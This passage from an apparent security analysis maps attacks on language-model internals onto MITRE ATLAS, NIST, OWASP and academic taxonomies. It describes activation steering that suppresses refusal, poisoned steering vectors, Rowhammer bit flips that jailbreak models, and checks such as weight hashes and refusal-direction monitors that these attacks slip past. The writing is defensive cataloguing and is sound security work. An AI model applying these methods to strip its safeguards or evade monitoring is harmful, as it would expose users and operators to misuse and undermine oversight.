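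The studies disagree about the cause. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls* attributes the effect to overlap between the steering vectors and the part of the activations that governs refusal. Korznikov and colleagues found almost no similarity between their harmful features and a known refusal direction. Both could be right, since they tested different kinds of vector. A provider could check each vector for overlap with the refusal direction before using it, but the results for Goodfire's features suggest that this check would miss some harmful vectors.

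A better repair may be to remove the part of a steering vector that damages safety. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* reports that this part contributes little to the vector's intended effect. The researchers search for a version of the vector without it, while preserving the intended effect and limiting needless refusals. This would help a provider that wants its steering to be safe, but it would not stop someone who wants to damage the model's safety.

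Steering may also put more than refusal at risk. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) examines whether a narrow change can make a model behave badly in unrelated areas, as earlier researchers had seen after fine-tuning.

### What a defender could see

Suppose an intruder on a company's servers changes the software that runs the model for customers. Whenever a request comes from a particular account, the software now loads a small vector and adds it to one layer's activations. The intruder then uses that account to ask for help with a scam.

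| Check | Would it reveal the steering? |
|---|---|
| Hash of the model file | No, because the weights on disk haven't changed |
| Filter on prompts | No, because the wording contains no trick |
| Network monitor | No, because requests and answers look like normal traffic |
| Record of the serving code and its settings | Yes, if it covers the part that the intruder changed |
| Checks on the model's answers | Possibly, if they reach the affected requests |

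A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file does. The company could hash the serving program as well as the model, and compare the results with the hashes of the versions its engineers approved. It would also have to hash configuration files and add-ons, since some serving software may let an operator switch on steering without changing the program.

A prompt filter may still stop the request for a scam if it blocks harmful subjects as well as jailbreak wording. The steering defeats only the model's own refusal, so a separate filter on prompts or answers can still help. But an intruder who can alter the serving program may be able to switch off filters that run on the same machine.

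Regular tests could catch steering that affects every user. The company would send the live service a fixed set of harmful requests and compare the answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. The set would have to be large, because a vector may work on only a few requests. The test would also have to check whole answers, because a search for refusal phrases can count a harmful answer as a refusal. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' examples, the steered model said it wouldn't write a scam email and then wrote one.

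In the scenario above, tests from any other account would look normal. The company could instead replay some of the suspect account's logged requests on a trusted copy, using the same settings, and look for differences too large for rounding to explain. This takes a lot of computation and only works if somebody already suspects the account.

### Who could steer a model

None of these studies reports a real attacker using steering. The research evidence is stronger for some attackers than for others.

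| Who | What they control | Who else could notice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of an open-weight model | Everything on their own machine | Nobody | Many experiments |
| Insider or intruder | The owner's serving program | The owner | Effect shown in experiments, but no reported attack |
| Supplier of a steering file | A vector or dataset that others download | The user who loads it | Research on poisoned files |
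| Supplier of a tampered runtime | The software that runs the model | The user or the software's other developers | Real compromises of AI software, none reported to involve steering |
| Customer of a steering service | The vector and its strength | The provider | A research test on a public service |

Someone with their own copy of a model has little need for steering, because editing the weights can have the same effect and works in any program that runs the edited model. Steering is more useful for experiments, since its strength can be adjusted or turned off without making a new copy. Korznikov and colleagues cite studies from 2023 onwards in which researchers designed steering vectors to jailbreak models, and one from 2024 that used steering to recover information a model was supposed to have unlearned.

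An intruder gains more by steering activations than by changing the weights, because companies have good reason to check the model file. Breaking in requires no new method. Anyone able to change the serving program could also steal data or install ordinary malware, and a defender might notice that before the steering.

**A supplier of steering files** can weaken the models of people who never meant to weaken them. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) describes a growing practice of sharing vectors, and the contrasting texts used to make them, so that others don't have to compute their own. The attack makes small changes to those texts. Suppose the small layer had a third activation, and the model used bullet lists whenever it was positive. A harmful request produces the activations (3, 2, −1). Adding a clean bullet-list vector of (0, 0, 2) gives (3, 2, 1), and the model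 still refuses. Adding a poisoned vector of (−1.5, 0, 2) instead gives (1.5, 2, 1), and the model answers in bullet points.

The user sees the bullet points they wanted. A careful user might download the texts, recompute the vector and find that it matches the published one, but this wouldn't reveal the attack, because the texts themselves are poisoned. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (2026) also covers hidden threats in the supply of steering vectors. A tampered runtime would be more powerful, since whoever controls the software can apply any vector at any time.

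**A customer of a steering service** can attack the model without breaking in. Goodfire offered a public API that let customers steer Llama 3.1 8B with its features. Korznikov and colleagues turned up the "brand identity" feature at the service's default settings, and the model wrote a scam email. When asked for instructions for cannibals, it presented its answer as background for a story. They give only a few examples, so the test doesn't measure how often the method works, but it shows that an attacker doesn't need to control the server.

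### The ATLAS entries

No technique in ATLAS release 2026.07 names steering or describes changing a model's activations. Activation Triggers (AML.T0084.002) covers the keywords and events that set off an AI agent, not the model's internal activations. Several other entries are close enough to steering to be worth checking.

MITRE's Modify AI Model Architecture (AML.T0018.001) covers adding or removing layers, adding operations before or after the model's own processing, and inserting a separate network into the calculation. This describes an attacker who builds the vector into the model as a new operation and saves the result. It fits the intruder in the scenario less well, because the parent technique, Manipulate AI Model, is about changing a model "artifact or its bundled components", and the intruder changed neither. The effects MITRE lists for the architecture entry, such as wasted computing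 power and worse performance, also suggest a broken model more than a compliant one.

Unsafe AI Artifacts (AML.T0011.000) is a good match for the poisoned steering file. MITRE revised the entry on 31 July 2026, and it now covers files that alter a model's "safety behavior" through features the software is meant to support. The attack doesn't need a software flaw, and the file may still work as the victim expects. The bullet-list vector meets this description. But the entry applies only when a victim loads the file, so it doesn't cover an intruder or customer who steers the model themselves. Its "Realized" label isn't evidence that steering attacks have happened, because the entry also covers model files that run malicious code.

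White-Box Optimization (AML.T0043.000) covers an attacker who uses full access to a model to refine a misleading input. An attacker might search for a steering vector in much the same way, but the vector isn't an input. MITRE also labels the entry as predictive AI only, so an analyst who filters for generative AI won't see it.

MITRE's White-Box Optimization entry comes close to describing a related attack, on input embeddings. Before its first layer, a language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Someone who controls the program running the model can change those numbers to values that don't correspond to any word. The prompt text stays the same, so a prompt filter can't detect the change. This attack is closer to altering an input than steering is, and the entry could cover it if MITRE extended it to generative models.

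LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) is the closest match for steering that suppresses refusal. The entry first describes the result, a model that ignores or overrides its safety behaviour, and steering can produce that. Besides prompting and weight changes, MITRE mentions changes to "safety mechanisms". One could stretch this phrase to include refusal in the activations, but a reader looking for ways to detect the attack would learn nothing about the serving program. The entry also doesn't cover steering for other purposes, such as making a bank's chatbot favour a particular investment.

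An analyst can describe some of the earlier steps more precisely. AI Software (AML.T0010.001) covers attacks through the supply of AI software, and specifically includes inference engines, the programs that run models. MITRE labels it Realized and cites the December 2022 compromise of a test version of PyTorch, a widely used AI library. An analyst could use this entry to record how a tampered inference engine got into a system, but not what it did to the activations.

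ATLAS could fill the gap with an entry like Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003), which MITRE added in July. It covers tampering with the templates and settings that assemble a model's input. According to its description, this can manipulate the output "without changing model weights". MITRE has therefore already accepted that an attack can deserve its own number even if it leaves the weights intact.

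### Steering as a defence

A researcher might object that steering is a tool, and that listing it as an attack technique would cast suspicion on people who use it to make models safer. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse more by adding the refusal direction. The published abstract of *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports that steering can raise the success rate of attacks by up to 57 per cent or lower it by up to 50 per cent, depending on the behaviour it targets. Other researchers steer models to study how the models represent truth or sentiment.

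This means an entry needs careful wording, but it is a poor reason to leave the entry out, as ATT&CK's treatment of ProcDump shows. An ATLAS entry could describe adversaries who alter a model's activations during use to suppress its safeguards, or to change its behaviour without its operator's knowledge. That description would exclude a researcher who studies a model on their own machine and a company that steers its own product's writing style.

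The cases in between are harder to classify. A customer who turns up "brand identity" to write advertisements sends the provider the same steering settings as one who wants a scam email, so the provider can't detect abuse from a log of vectors without the requests and answers. A company that accidentally weakens a model's refusals by steering it to produce JSON hasn't attacked anyone. This belongs in the advice on testing, as does accidental damage from fine-tuning. *Steering Externalities* recommends attacking a steered model in tests before deploying it.

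### The four questions

ATLAS has no specific entry for steering. LLM Jailbreak covers the result when steering removes refusals, and Unsafe AI Artifacts covers a poisoned steering file. If an intruder steers a company's model for some other purpose, only the architecture entry applies, and it fits loosely.

The entries separate the poisoned file from direct steering, which is useful because a user who loads a file and a company that runs a server need different protection. However, they don't separate steering from changes to the weights. Steering should have its own entry by Strom and colleagues' test, since comparing model files detects a weight edit but misses steering. It would fit naturally under Manipulate AI Model, next to the entry on prompt construction, but MITRE would have to widen the parent technique to include the program that runs the model.

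No single tactic fits every attacker. Impact, which MITRE defines partly as manipulating a victim's AI systems, suits an intruder who makes a company's model misbehave. Defense Evasion, one of the tactics listed for LLM Jailbreak, roughly suits the customer of a steering service. The poisoned file comes under Execution, which MITRE defines as running malicious code, although a steering vector is a list of numbers, not code. Resource Development is again the least bad choice for someone steering a private copy.

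Some of the general mitigations in ATLAS would help, but a defender would have to work out which. Code Signing, which means checking that software has a valid digital signature before it runs, would make the serving program harder to swap. Generative AI Guardrails include filters on a model's answers, which work whether or not anyone has steered the model. Verify AI Artifacts is more likely to mislead, because MITRE recommends checking that files haven't changed, and that check would pass both the intruder's server, where the model file is intact, and the poisoned vector, which is unchanged since its author published it. An entry for steering could recommend that the operator include the serving program and its settings in the check, and that the user retest the model with the vector switched on.

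## Flipping bits of weights held in memory

To run a model, a computer copies its weights from the model file into memory, where an attacker can change them without touching the file. On some memory chips, the attacker doesn't need permission to write to the victim's memory, because a physical weakness lets one program change another's data.

### Why one bit matters so much

Most computer memory is DRAM, which stores each bit as a tiny electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the computer keeps refreshing it. The cells lie in rows so close together that very heavy use of one row can disturb the charge in its neighbours. If the charge in a cell changes enough before the next refresh, its bit flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. This effect, called Rowhammer, is a security problem because neighbouring rows can belong to different users.

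The damage depends on which bit flips. Language models often store a weight in 16 bits: one for the sign, five for the exponent (a power of two) and ten for the mantissa (the digits multiplied by that power of two). *PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a weight of about −0.109, or −1.75 × 2⁻⁴. The computer adds 15 to the exponent before storing it, so −4 is stored as 11, or 01011 in binary.

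| Bit flipped | Stored exponent | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 01011 | −1.75 × 2⁻⁴ = −0.109 |
| One mantissa bit | 01011 | −1.875 × 2⁻⁴ = −0.117 |
| Highest exponent bit | 11011 | −1.75 × 2¹² = −7,168 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which makes the weight 65,536 times larger. The layer's output then depends almost entirely on that one weight. In the small layer with four weights, the same bit flipped from 1 to 0, which turned a weight of 2 into 0.

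### Ruining an image model

Models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits in the memory of a separate graphics card. They got eight flips in the four memory banks they tested on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that some cloud companies also rent out. They found none on an A100, a data-centre GPU, or on an RTX 3080 laptop GPU.

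They then used four of the flips against five image-recognition models running on the same GPU as their own program. For each flip they made 50 attempts per model, hitting a different weight each time, and reported the worst result. Two of the flips hit the highest exponent bit and cut average accuracy from 71 per cent to below 0.1 per cent, about what guessing among the test's 1,000 categories would give. The other two hit mantissa bits and made almost no difference.

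The attacker didn't have to choose the weight carefully. With one of the damaging flips, eight attempts were enough to cut the models' accuracy by over 99 per cent on average. But a model this badly broken is easy to notice, and none of the five models was a language model.

### Removing refusals

Coalson and colleagues wanted a language model that would answer harmful requests but otherwise work normally, so they had to choose which bits to flip carefully. Their search program estimated which weights mattered most, tried flips one at a time, and kept the best one before looking for the next. Finding 25 bits in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights took about nine days on one GPU. An attacker could run this search in private on a downloaded copy of the model.

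When the researchers rewarded flips only for producing a compliant opening, one altered model promised instructions for buying a gun illegally, then wrote "Just kidding!" and refused. They therefore searched for flips that also made the rest of the answer harmful.

| | Any bit could be flipped | Attack on a real A6000 |
|---|---|---|
| Open models jailbroken | 10 | 5 |
| What the attack used | 5 to 25 flips | Two vulnerable physical locations |
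| Success rate on harmful requests | 80–98% | 69–91% |

The first column is an upper limit, because an attacker can flip only some of the bits in real memory. The second column is much stronger evidence of a practical threat, although the researchers chose the conditions. Attacker and victim shared a GPU, error correction was off, and the memory-management software placed the victim's weights in a predictable location.

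The altered models performed nearly as well as before on ordinary tasks. Their activations didn't show the suppressed refusal that Coalson and colleagues saw with other jailbreaks, so a monitor that checked only the refusal direction might miss the attack.

An attacker who only wants forbidden answers seems to have little reason to flip bits, because someone who knows the weights of an open model can usually download it and edit out the refusals in their own copy. Flipping bits makes more sense for someone who wants to embarrass the company serving the model or harm its customers. It could also be useful against a private model derived from a public one, since Coalson and colleagues found that the same flips often work on related models.

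### Other targets in 2026

Researchers have since tried to cause other kinds of misbehaviour. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) describes an attack meant to make a model generate text endlessly, which would waste the owner's computing power. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) extends the method to models that carry out tasks in several stages. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, by Li, Meng and colleagues, reports that a single bit flip can plant a backdoor in a neural network.

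The number of bits an attacker can flip varies widely between machines. *TFL* (2026), another targeted attack on language models, was limited to at most 50 flips, and the researchers found about 5.5 million flippable bits in their test machine's memory.

An attacker can also flip bits in activations. A serving program often keeps some activations for text it has already processed, called the KV cache, and shares them between requests that begin with the same text. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) simulates bit flips in this cache. Such an attack affects only the requests that share the damaged part of the cache.

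### Defences and real deployments

The main defence is error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits to check the data. On workstation GPUs like the A6000, ECC appears to work on blocks of 16 bytes, enough for eight weights. It corrects one wrong bit in a block and detects two, but three or more can go undetected. In the GPUHammer tests, ECC slowed AI programs by 3 to 10 per cent. It also takes up about 6 per cent of the memory, so owners often leave it off.

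ECC would have stopped the GPUHammer attack, but it looks less dependable since *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) raised the number of bit flips on an A6000 from 16 to about 114,000 per gigabyte with ECC off. The figure on an A5000 was about 378,000. Across four GPU models, the study found 387 blocks with two flipped bits and two blocks with three.

With ECC on, the new attack caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000. Each one made the GPU unusable until somebody reset it. The researchers also showed that an ordinary user could gain administrator rights despite ECC, but they did not change a model's weights this way. Quietly removing a model's refusals would still be much harder with ECC on, because the attacker needs to flip particular bits and most multiple flips crash the GPU. But an attacker with administrator rights may not need to flip more bits, since they could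 copy or replace the model by ordinary means.

Operators have other options, and several of them would work together.

| Defence | What it does | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| ECC | Corrects single flips and detects double ones | GPUThor caused crashes and gained administrator rights with it on |
| Keeping customers in separate memory | Stops one customer disturbing another's data | The operator can't share each GPU as flexibly |
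| Checking the weights in memory | Reveals a changed weight | Takes time and misses flips in cached activations |
| Reloading the model from its file | Restores the weights | The attacker can try again |

NVIDIA sells one feature that divides a GPU's memory between customers and another that gives a customer the whole GPU. Either would have prevented the GPUHammer attack on another customer's model. The A100 and newer data-centre GPUs such as the H100 have error correction built into their memory chips. This may be why no bits flipped in the A100, though its memory could also be harder to disturb.

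The physical experiments therefore apply most directly to a company that rents part of a workstation GPU and runs an open model on it. They are much weaker evidence about a large developer that has whole data-centre GPUs to itself. None of these studies reports such an attack outside a laboratory.

### Where MITRE lists the attack

Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a survey from the Japan AI Safety Institute, included Rowhammer among eleven major attacks on AI systems and found no match for it in MITRE's ATLAS. That now seems slightly too strict, because the ATLAS entry Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) covers direct changes to weights, including flipped bits. They used an earlier release of ATLAS, in which the parent technique was called Backdoor ML Model. They may not have counted the entry because that name suggests a hidden trigger.

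Even so, an analyst would have to work this out, because none of the ATLAS entries on manipulating models, gaining access to them or jailbreaking them mentions faults in memory. Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041) covers tampering with the surroundings a model's data comes from, such as the scene in front of a camera, not with the memory holding its weights.

MITRE's lists of hardware problems are more explicit. Its Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) describes flaws in products instead of attackers' actions. *CWE-1256* covers hardware that gives software too much control over physical behaviour, and uses Rowhammer as an example. MITRE included the entry in its list of the most important hardware weaknesses in 2021 and kept it in *2025 Most Important Hardware Weaknesses* (2025). SecurityWeek quotes MITRE as explaining that the entries it kept are "commonly observed in practice". But CWE-1256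 also covers tampering with voltage and clock speed, so MITRE's explanation doesn't show that criminals are using Rowhammer.

MITRE also has a catalogue, EMB3D, of threats to embedded devices, which are computers built into other equipment. Its entry *TID-110* describes Rowhammer by name and lists the evidence for it as "Proof of Concept".

The evidence on whether ATT&CK covers these attacks is indirect. MITRE's D3FEND, a catalogue of defences, can link weaknesses to attack techniques, but its page for the weakness CWE-1256 (*Improper Restriction of Software Interfaces to Hardware Features*) lists no related offensive or defensive techniques. An analyst could use ATT&CK's general entry for exploits that raise an intruder's privileges. That entry would suit the administrator-rights attack in GPUThor, but it wouldn't record a change to a model's weights.

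### Is the missing victim to blame?

The attacks on private copies suggested that ATLAS has gaps because a catalogue written for defenders can't easily describe an attack that has no victim. Bit-flipping is a good test of this explanation because it has a victim, the company whose model shares the GPU with the attacker. The cloud provider owns the machine and can find out who else was using it.

The attack can also leave evidence. With ECC on, the GPU counts the errors it corrects, and an uncorrectable error stops every program running on it. With ECC off, the victim can compare the weights in memory with the file, provided nobody has reloaded the model. Yet ATLAS has no separate entry for the attack. The lack of a victim may explain why ATLAS handles private copies badly, but it can't explain this omission, because here there is a victim.

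The format does not seem to be the obstacle either. MITRE has already written an entry for the same physical attack in EMB3D, which includes threats known only from proofs of concept or theoretical research, according to MITRE's *EMB3D Background*. An ATLAS version would mainly need to add the attack's effect on the model.

A lack of real incidents is a plausible reason to leave bit-flipping out of ATT&CK, but a poor reason to leave it out of ATLAS, where MITRE's "Feasible" label allows for laboratory evidence. For example, ATLAS gives that label to Invert AI Model (AML.T0024.001), which reconstructs training data from a model's answers. MITRE may regard bit-flipping as one more way to poison a model, or perhaps nobody has proposed an entry. Either way, MITRE could add one without changing how ATLAS works.

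### The four questions

The ATLAS entry Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) covers flipping bits in weights, but its description doesn't mention memory. No entry is a good match for bit flips in cached activations. The hardware lists include Rowhammer but not its effects on AI models, so the fullest record available today would combine AML.T0018.000 with CWE-1256.

The Poison AI Model entry doesn't distinguish bit-flipping from retraining a model or editing its file, although the defences differ. By the test Strom and colleagues set for ATT&CK, bit-flipping deserves its own entry. That entry could cover weights and cached activations, since ECC and separate memory protect both. It would need to list a new way of disturbing memory only if the method changed the defence, as GPUThor partly did by making ECC less reliable.

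MITRE's tactics only partly fit this attack. AI Attack Staging suits the search for useful bits but not flipping them on the victim's GPU, which is the attack itself. Persistence is misleading, because MITRE defines it as keeping access across restarts, and reloading the model removes the flipped bits. Impact fits an attacker who wants to ruin a company's model or make it harm customers. The names of two ATLAS techniques, Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031) and Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029), suit that aim, but MITRE describes both as attacks through a model's inputs.

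The mitigations linked to Poison AI Model give operators little help against bit flips, because code signing and model validation both happen too early to catch a later flip. CWE-1256 recommends restricting access to features such as clock speed and voltage, but memory can't be restricted in the same way because every program needs it. For Rowhammer itself, the entry recommends redesigning the memory chips, which it describes as impossible for existing devices. A useful ATLAS entry would recommend turning on ECC, monitoring its error counts, preventing untrusted users from sharing the same memory, and checking the weights while the model is running.

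## The same attacks in NIST's, OWASP's and academic classifications

ATLAS sorts attacks by the attacker's purpose at each stage, which fits few of the attacks on weights and activations. Other classifications sort attacks by the damage they do, how they work, or the defence they get past. Looking up the same attacks in those classifications should show whether the gaps in ATLAS come from the way it sorts attacks.

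### How NIST describes an attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, which describes each attack along five axes. The right-hand column below applies the axes to a customer who uses a fine-tuning service to get a model that no longer refuses.

| Axis | Options for generative AI | The customer |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Generative (the alternative is predictive) | Generative |
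| Life-cycle stage | Training or deployment | Training |
| Goal | Disrupt the service, make the system misbehave, obtain private information, or enable misuse | Enable misuse |
| Capabilities | Control of training data, queries, the documents a model reads, or the model itself | Control of the model |
| Knowledge | Full (white-box), minimal (black-box) or partial (gray-box) | Partial or minimal |

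The most useful difference from ATLAS is the misuse goal, which no ATLAS tactic quite matches. Vassilev and colleagues define it as getting around "technical restrictions imposed by the GenAI system's owner on its use", which is what this customer wants to do. The definition fits a downloaded copy less well, because the person running it could fairly claim to own the system.

NIST's classification of attacker capabilities also covers customers of a fine-tuning service, for whom ATLAS has no access technique. Vassilev and colleagues define model control as the ability to change a model's parameters, and give public fine-tuning APIs and openly available weights as examples. The drawback is that this puts both under one capability, although a provider can monitor only what happens through its own API.

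They are more precise about queries, noting that an API may or may not let users add a logit bias or see log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues used these two features to recover a model's last layer. They list restricting both features as a possible defence. An analyst could therefore use the capability axis to separate parameter recovery from imitation, which needs only text.

### What NIST's index leaves out

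The 2025 edition added an index that numbers the attacks. In slides about the new edition, Vassilev says that the index allows detailed references and helps companies build products that check compliance. Cisco, whose staff co-wrote the taxonomy, also expects it to make particular attacks easier to cite in other documents. An attack that appears only in the text is therefore easy to overlook.

| Subject | Index for predictive AI | Index for generative AI |
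|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "Model Extraction (ID: NISTAML.031)" | No entry for extracting a model |
| Fine-tuning | No entry | No entry |
| Misuse | No such heading | "Misuse Violations (ID: NISTAML.04)", with Prompt Injection as its only attack |

Vassilev and colleagues use the term "fine-tuning circumvention" for fine-tuning that removes refusals or other safety measures built into a model. They define it in the glossary and list it under misuse in their diagram of attacks on generative AI, but they don't number it, so it isn't in the index. A compliance product built from the index would check for prompt injection under misuse but not for this kind of fine-tuning.

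Model extraction has a similar problem. The diagram includes it among attacks on generative AI, but the text describes the attack by Carlini and colleagues under NISTAML.038, which the index calls Data Extraction. An analyst would have to choose between that number and one the index reserves for predictive AI.

On its web page for the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, NIST acknowledges an error on the first page of the index but doesn't say what it is. The index lists generative privacy attacks, where one would expect model extraction, on its second page. NIST plans to update the taxonomy every year, so a later edition could fix these omissions without changing the five axes.

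The other attacks fit less well:

- **Editing weights** comes closest to Model Poisoning, which means changing a trained model directly to add malicious functions. The index gives this three numbers, for disruption, misbehaviour and supply-chain attacks, but none for misuse. "Fine-tuning circumvention" would describe the editor's aim, but its definition requires fine-tuning.
- **Steering** has no entry. For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues list control over source code as a capability, including changes to third-party libraries. This could describe an intruder who alters the program that runs a model, but they don't list it for generative AI.
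- **Bit flips** have no entry either. Vassilev and colleagues mention Rowhammer only as a way to extract a model, and their glossary describes it as a way to infer secrets held in memory.

NIST's taxonomy does not cover stealing a weight file. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that run AI to traditional security taxonomies, much as MITRE refers ATLAS readers to ATT&CK.

### OWASP's ten risks

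OWASP, the Open Web Application Security Project, is best known for a list of the ten most serious risks to web applications. Its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* is a similar list for software built on language models. Kiribuchi and colleagues describe the 2025 version as clear and practical, but point out that it doesn't aim to classify attackers' techniques in detail.

In that version, OWASP puts copying a model through its API under Unbounded Consumption, which mostly covers overloading a service or running up its costs. An earlier edition listed Model Theft separately. The grouping makes some sense for a company that runs a service, because usage limits help against both overuse and copying, though they help less when the copying is spread over thousands of accounts.

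In OWASP's list, tampering with a model falls under two headings. Supply Chain covers cases where a company downloads a model that somebody else has altered, and Data and Model Poisoning covers interference with the model or its training data. Neither is much use for describing what people do with their own copies of a model. Steering and bit flips have no heading of their own. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses concerns the searchable stores of text that applications give to models, not steering vectors.

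OWASP writes mainly for people who build applications, many of whom rent access to a model and never handle its weights. For them, a short list of common risks is more useful than separate entries for five ways of changing a model.

### Sorting attacks by how they work

In their June 2025 survey *Securing AI Systems*, Kiribuchi and colleagues object to how NIST repeats an attack under each goal it serves. They sort attacks by technical method into eleven types (A to K) and list eleven impacts separately. Adversarial Fine-tuning is attack J, and Safeguard Bypass is impact 8.

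This scheme avoids the double counting that ATLAS allows, where analysts could record the same retraining as a poisoned model or as a jailbreak. Here they would all record it as attack J with impact 8.

The scheme also lists two impacts for Rowhammer (attack K), model leakage and model malfunction. The survey cites DeepSteal, which used bit flips to recover some of a model's weights, and FrameFlip, which damaged a model's performance by flipping bits in the code that runs it. An operator who checked only the weights in memory would miss FrameFlip, because it doesn't change them.

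Other attacks on the inside of a model still don't fit the survey's classification. Editing out refusals would be attack C, Model Poisoning, because it changes the model directly, but the survey doesn't link that attack to Safeguard Bypass. Steering isn't among the eleven types. For fine-tuning, the survey recommends controlling access to fine-tuning interfaces and monitoring the model's behaviour. Neither defence works on a downloaded copy, although one of the studies the survey cites for the fine-tuning attack concerns open models.

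Kiribuchi and colleagues exclude ordinary theft of a model file but discuss imitation of a model. They distinguish model extraction from distillation by intent and authorisation, so a developer who distils its own model isn't attacking it. They also note that many providers' terms forbid distillation by customers. Like ATLAS, they don't settle whether an openly paying customer who distils a model is attacking it.

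### What ATLAS lacked in 2025, and what it has now

Kiribuchi and colleagues also compared their list with NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS. They found no NIST entry for adversarial fine-tuning, but NIST's report does cover it outside the index. They matched Rowhammer to NIST's Model Extraction, which covers Rowhammer only when it is used to steal weights.

They named five attacks that ATLAS didn't show. The right-hand column compares these with ATLAS release 2026.07.

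| Attack | Closest match in release 2026.07 |
|---|---|
| Attribute inference: working out a hidden fact about someone in the training data | The broad technique for taking private information through an API, AML.T0024 |
| Property inference: working out a statistic about the whole training set | AML.T0024 again |
| Prompt stealing: working out the prompt behind a generated image | None close; the entry on extracting system prompts concerns a model's hidden instructions |
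| Adversarial fine-tuning | Several entries cover it, but it has no number of its own |
| Rowhammer | Poison AI Model covers the changed weights without mentioning memory |

ATLAS's names and numbers have changed since the survey. In the survey's table, AML.T0018.001 is Inject Payload, but in release 2026.07 it is Modify AI Model Architecture. The survey lists Publish Poisoned Models as AML.T0058, but published models are now under AML.T0115.001. Recording the release as well as the number when mapping incidents to ATLAS helps later readers find the right entry.

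### How ATLAS can be both incomplete and the most comprehensive

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) judged ATLAS more favourably in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*. They scored 16 security frameworks against threats to systems in which several AI agents work together, and rated ATLAS the most comprehensive catalogue for the model and its supply chain.

This is consistent with the gaps that Kiribuchi and colleagues found. A catalogue can cover more than others and still lack entries for particular attacks, especially when some of the others are mainly about governance or agents. ATLAS also changed between the two studies.

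The review also covered different threats. Nguyen and colleagues had a generative AI model propose about 1,700 threats, which they organised into 193 main ones after a certified specialist reviewed them. They told the model to explain how each threat differed from risks already known for single AI systems, including those in NIST's taxonomy. That instruction would tend to exclude fine-tuning and extraction. The review is useful evidence about agents, but it provides little evidence about how well ATLAS describes attacks on weights.

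The review's percentages also need careful reading. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, a separate project from the Top 10, came first with "65.3% coverage", yet the review found that no framework covered most of any category. Both could be true if the percentage is an average score divided by a maximum of three. If the lowest possible score was one, a framework that addressed none of the threats would still get 33 per cent.

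The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls ATLAS one of the most comprehensive efforts of its kind but finds gaps in its coverage of harmful content, attacks that combine text with other media, and agent coordination. It also criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of looking ahead. This reliance may explain why ATLAS lacks some speculative attacks, but not why it lacks separate entries for steering and bit flips, which researchers have documented in many experiments.

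### An audit of 932 papers

In May 2026, Iyer, Jamshidi and two colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks collected attacks from 932 research papers instead of starting with an organisation's list. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, they checked which of those attacks public benchmarks test.

The researchers used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to pick out named attacks from the papers. It found 6,366 mentions in 863 of the papers and none in the other 69. The researchers merged different names for the same attack, which left 2,521 attack groups. They sorted these into a taxonomy with 507 classes at its lowest level. The papers supplied examples for 401 of the classes, and the researchers added the other 106 from security literature and their own reasoning about possible threats.

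They also placed each class in a grid with four rows and six columns. The rows are the attacker's goals: bypassing safety training, hijacking a system or its tools, obtaining information, and disrupting a service. The columns group attacks by the defence they get past, a criterion close to the test that Strom and colleagues set for new ATT&CK entries.

| Column | What the attack gets past | Classes | Cells tested, out of four |
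|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional | The priority of some instructions over others | 110 | 1, partly |
| Persuasion | Safety training | 122 | 1 |
| Obfuscation | Filters on inputs | 132 | 1 |
| Cross-modal | Safety measures that cover only text | 61 | 1, partly |
| Indirect injection | The boundary between trusted and outside text | 49 | 2 |
| Model internals | Protection of the model's architecture and internal representations | 33 | 0 |

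The six benchmarks (HarmBench, InjecAgent, AgentDojo, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT) together covered at most six of the 24 cells. Iyer and colleagues say the three largest, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, have no cells in common, but their table puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two. Only HarmBench shares no cells with the other two.

No benchmark tested any of the 33 classes under model internals, but researchers have used benchmark requests to measure such attacks. Kuo and colleagues used requests from AdvBench and HarmBench to test edited models, and Iyer and colleagues cite a steering study in which a model's refusals on AdvBench fell from 82 to 2 per cent. The benchmarks supply harmful requests that researchers can use with any attack, but they lack a standard set of attacks on a model's internals that would let two developers test their models in the same way.

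The 33 classes also include attacks that don't change weights or activations, such as membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. Thirteen of the classes bypass safety training, 13 obtain information and seven disrupt a service.

### How far the classifications can be trusted

Gemini made 95 per cent of the classifications by comparing an attack's description with the list of classes. The researchers checked 200 of these and judged 184, or 92 per cent, to be correct. Only two of the 16 errors put an attack in the wrong broad category. Accuracy was lower for attacks on information, the category that contains model extraction, where 73 per cent of the 15 examples were judged correct.

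Two people then classified 115 attacks separately. The researchers also had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, repeat Gemini's work on the 200 attacks.

| Agreement (per cent) | Row (4) | Cell (24) | Class (507) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | Not given | 86.1 | 70.4 |
| Gemini and Claude | 94.5 | 80.5 | 63.0 |

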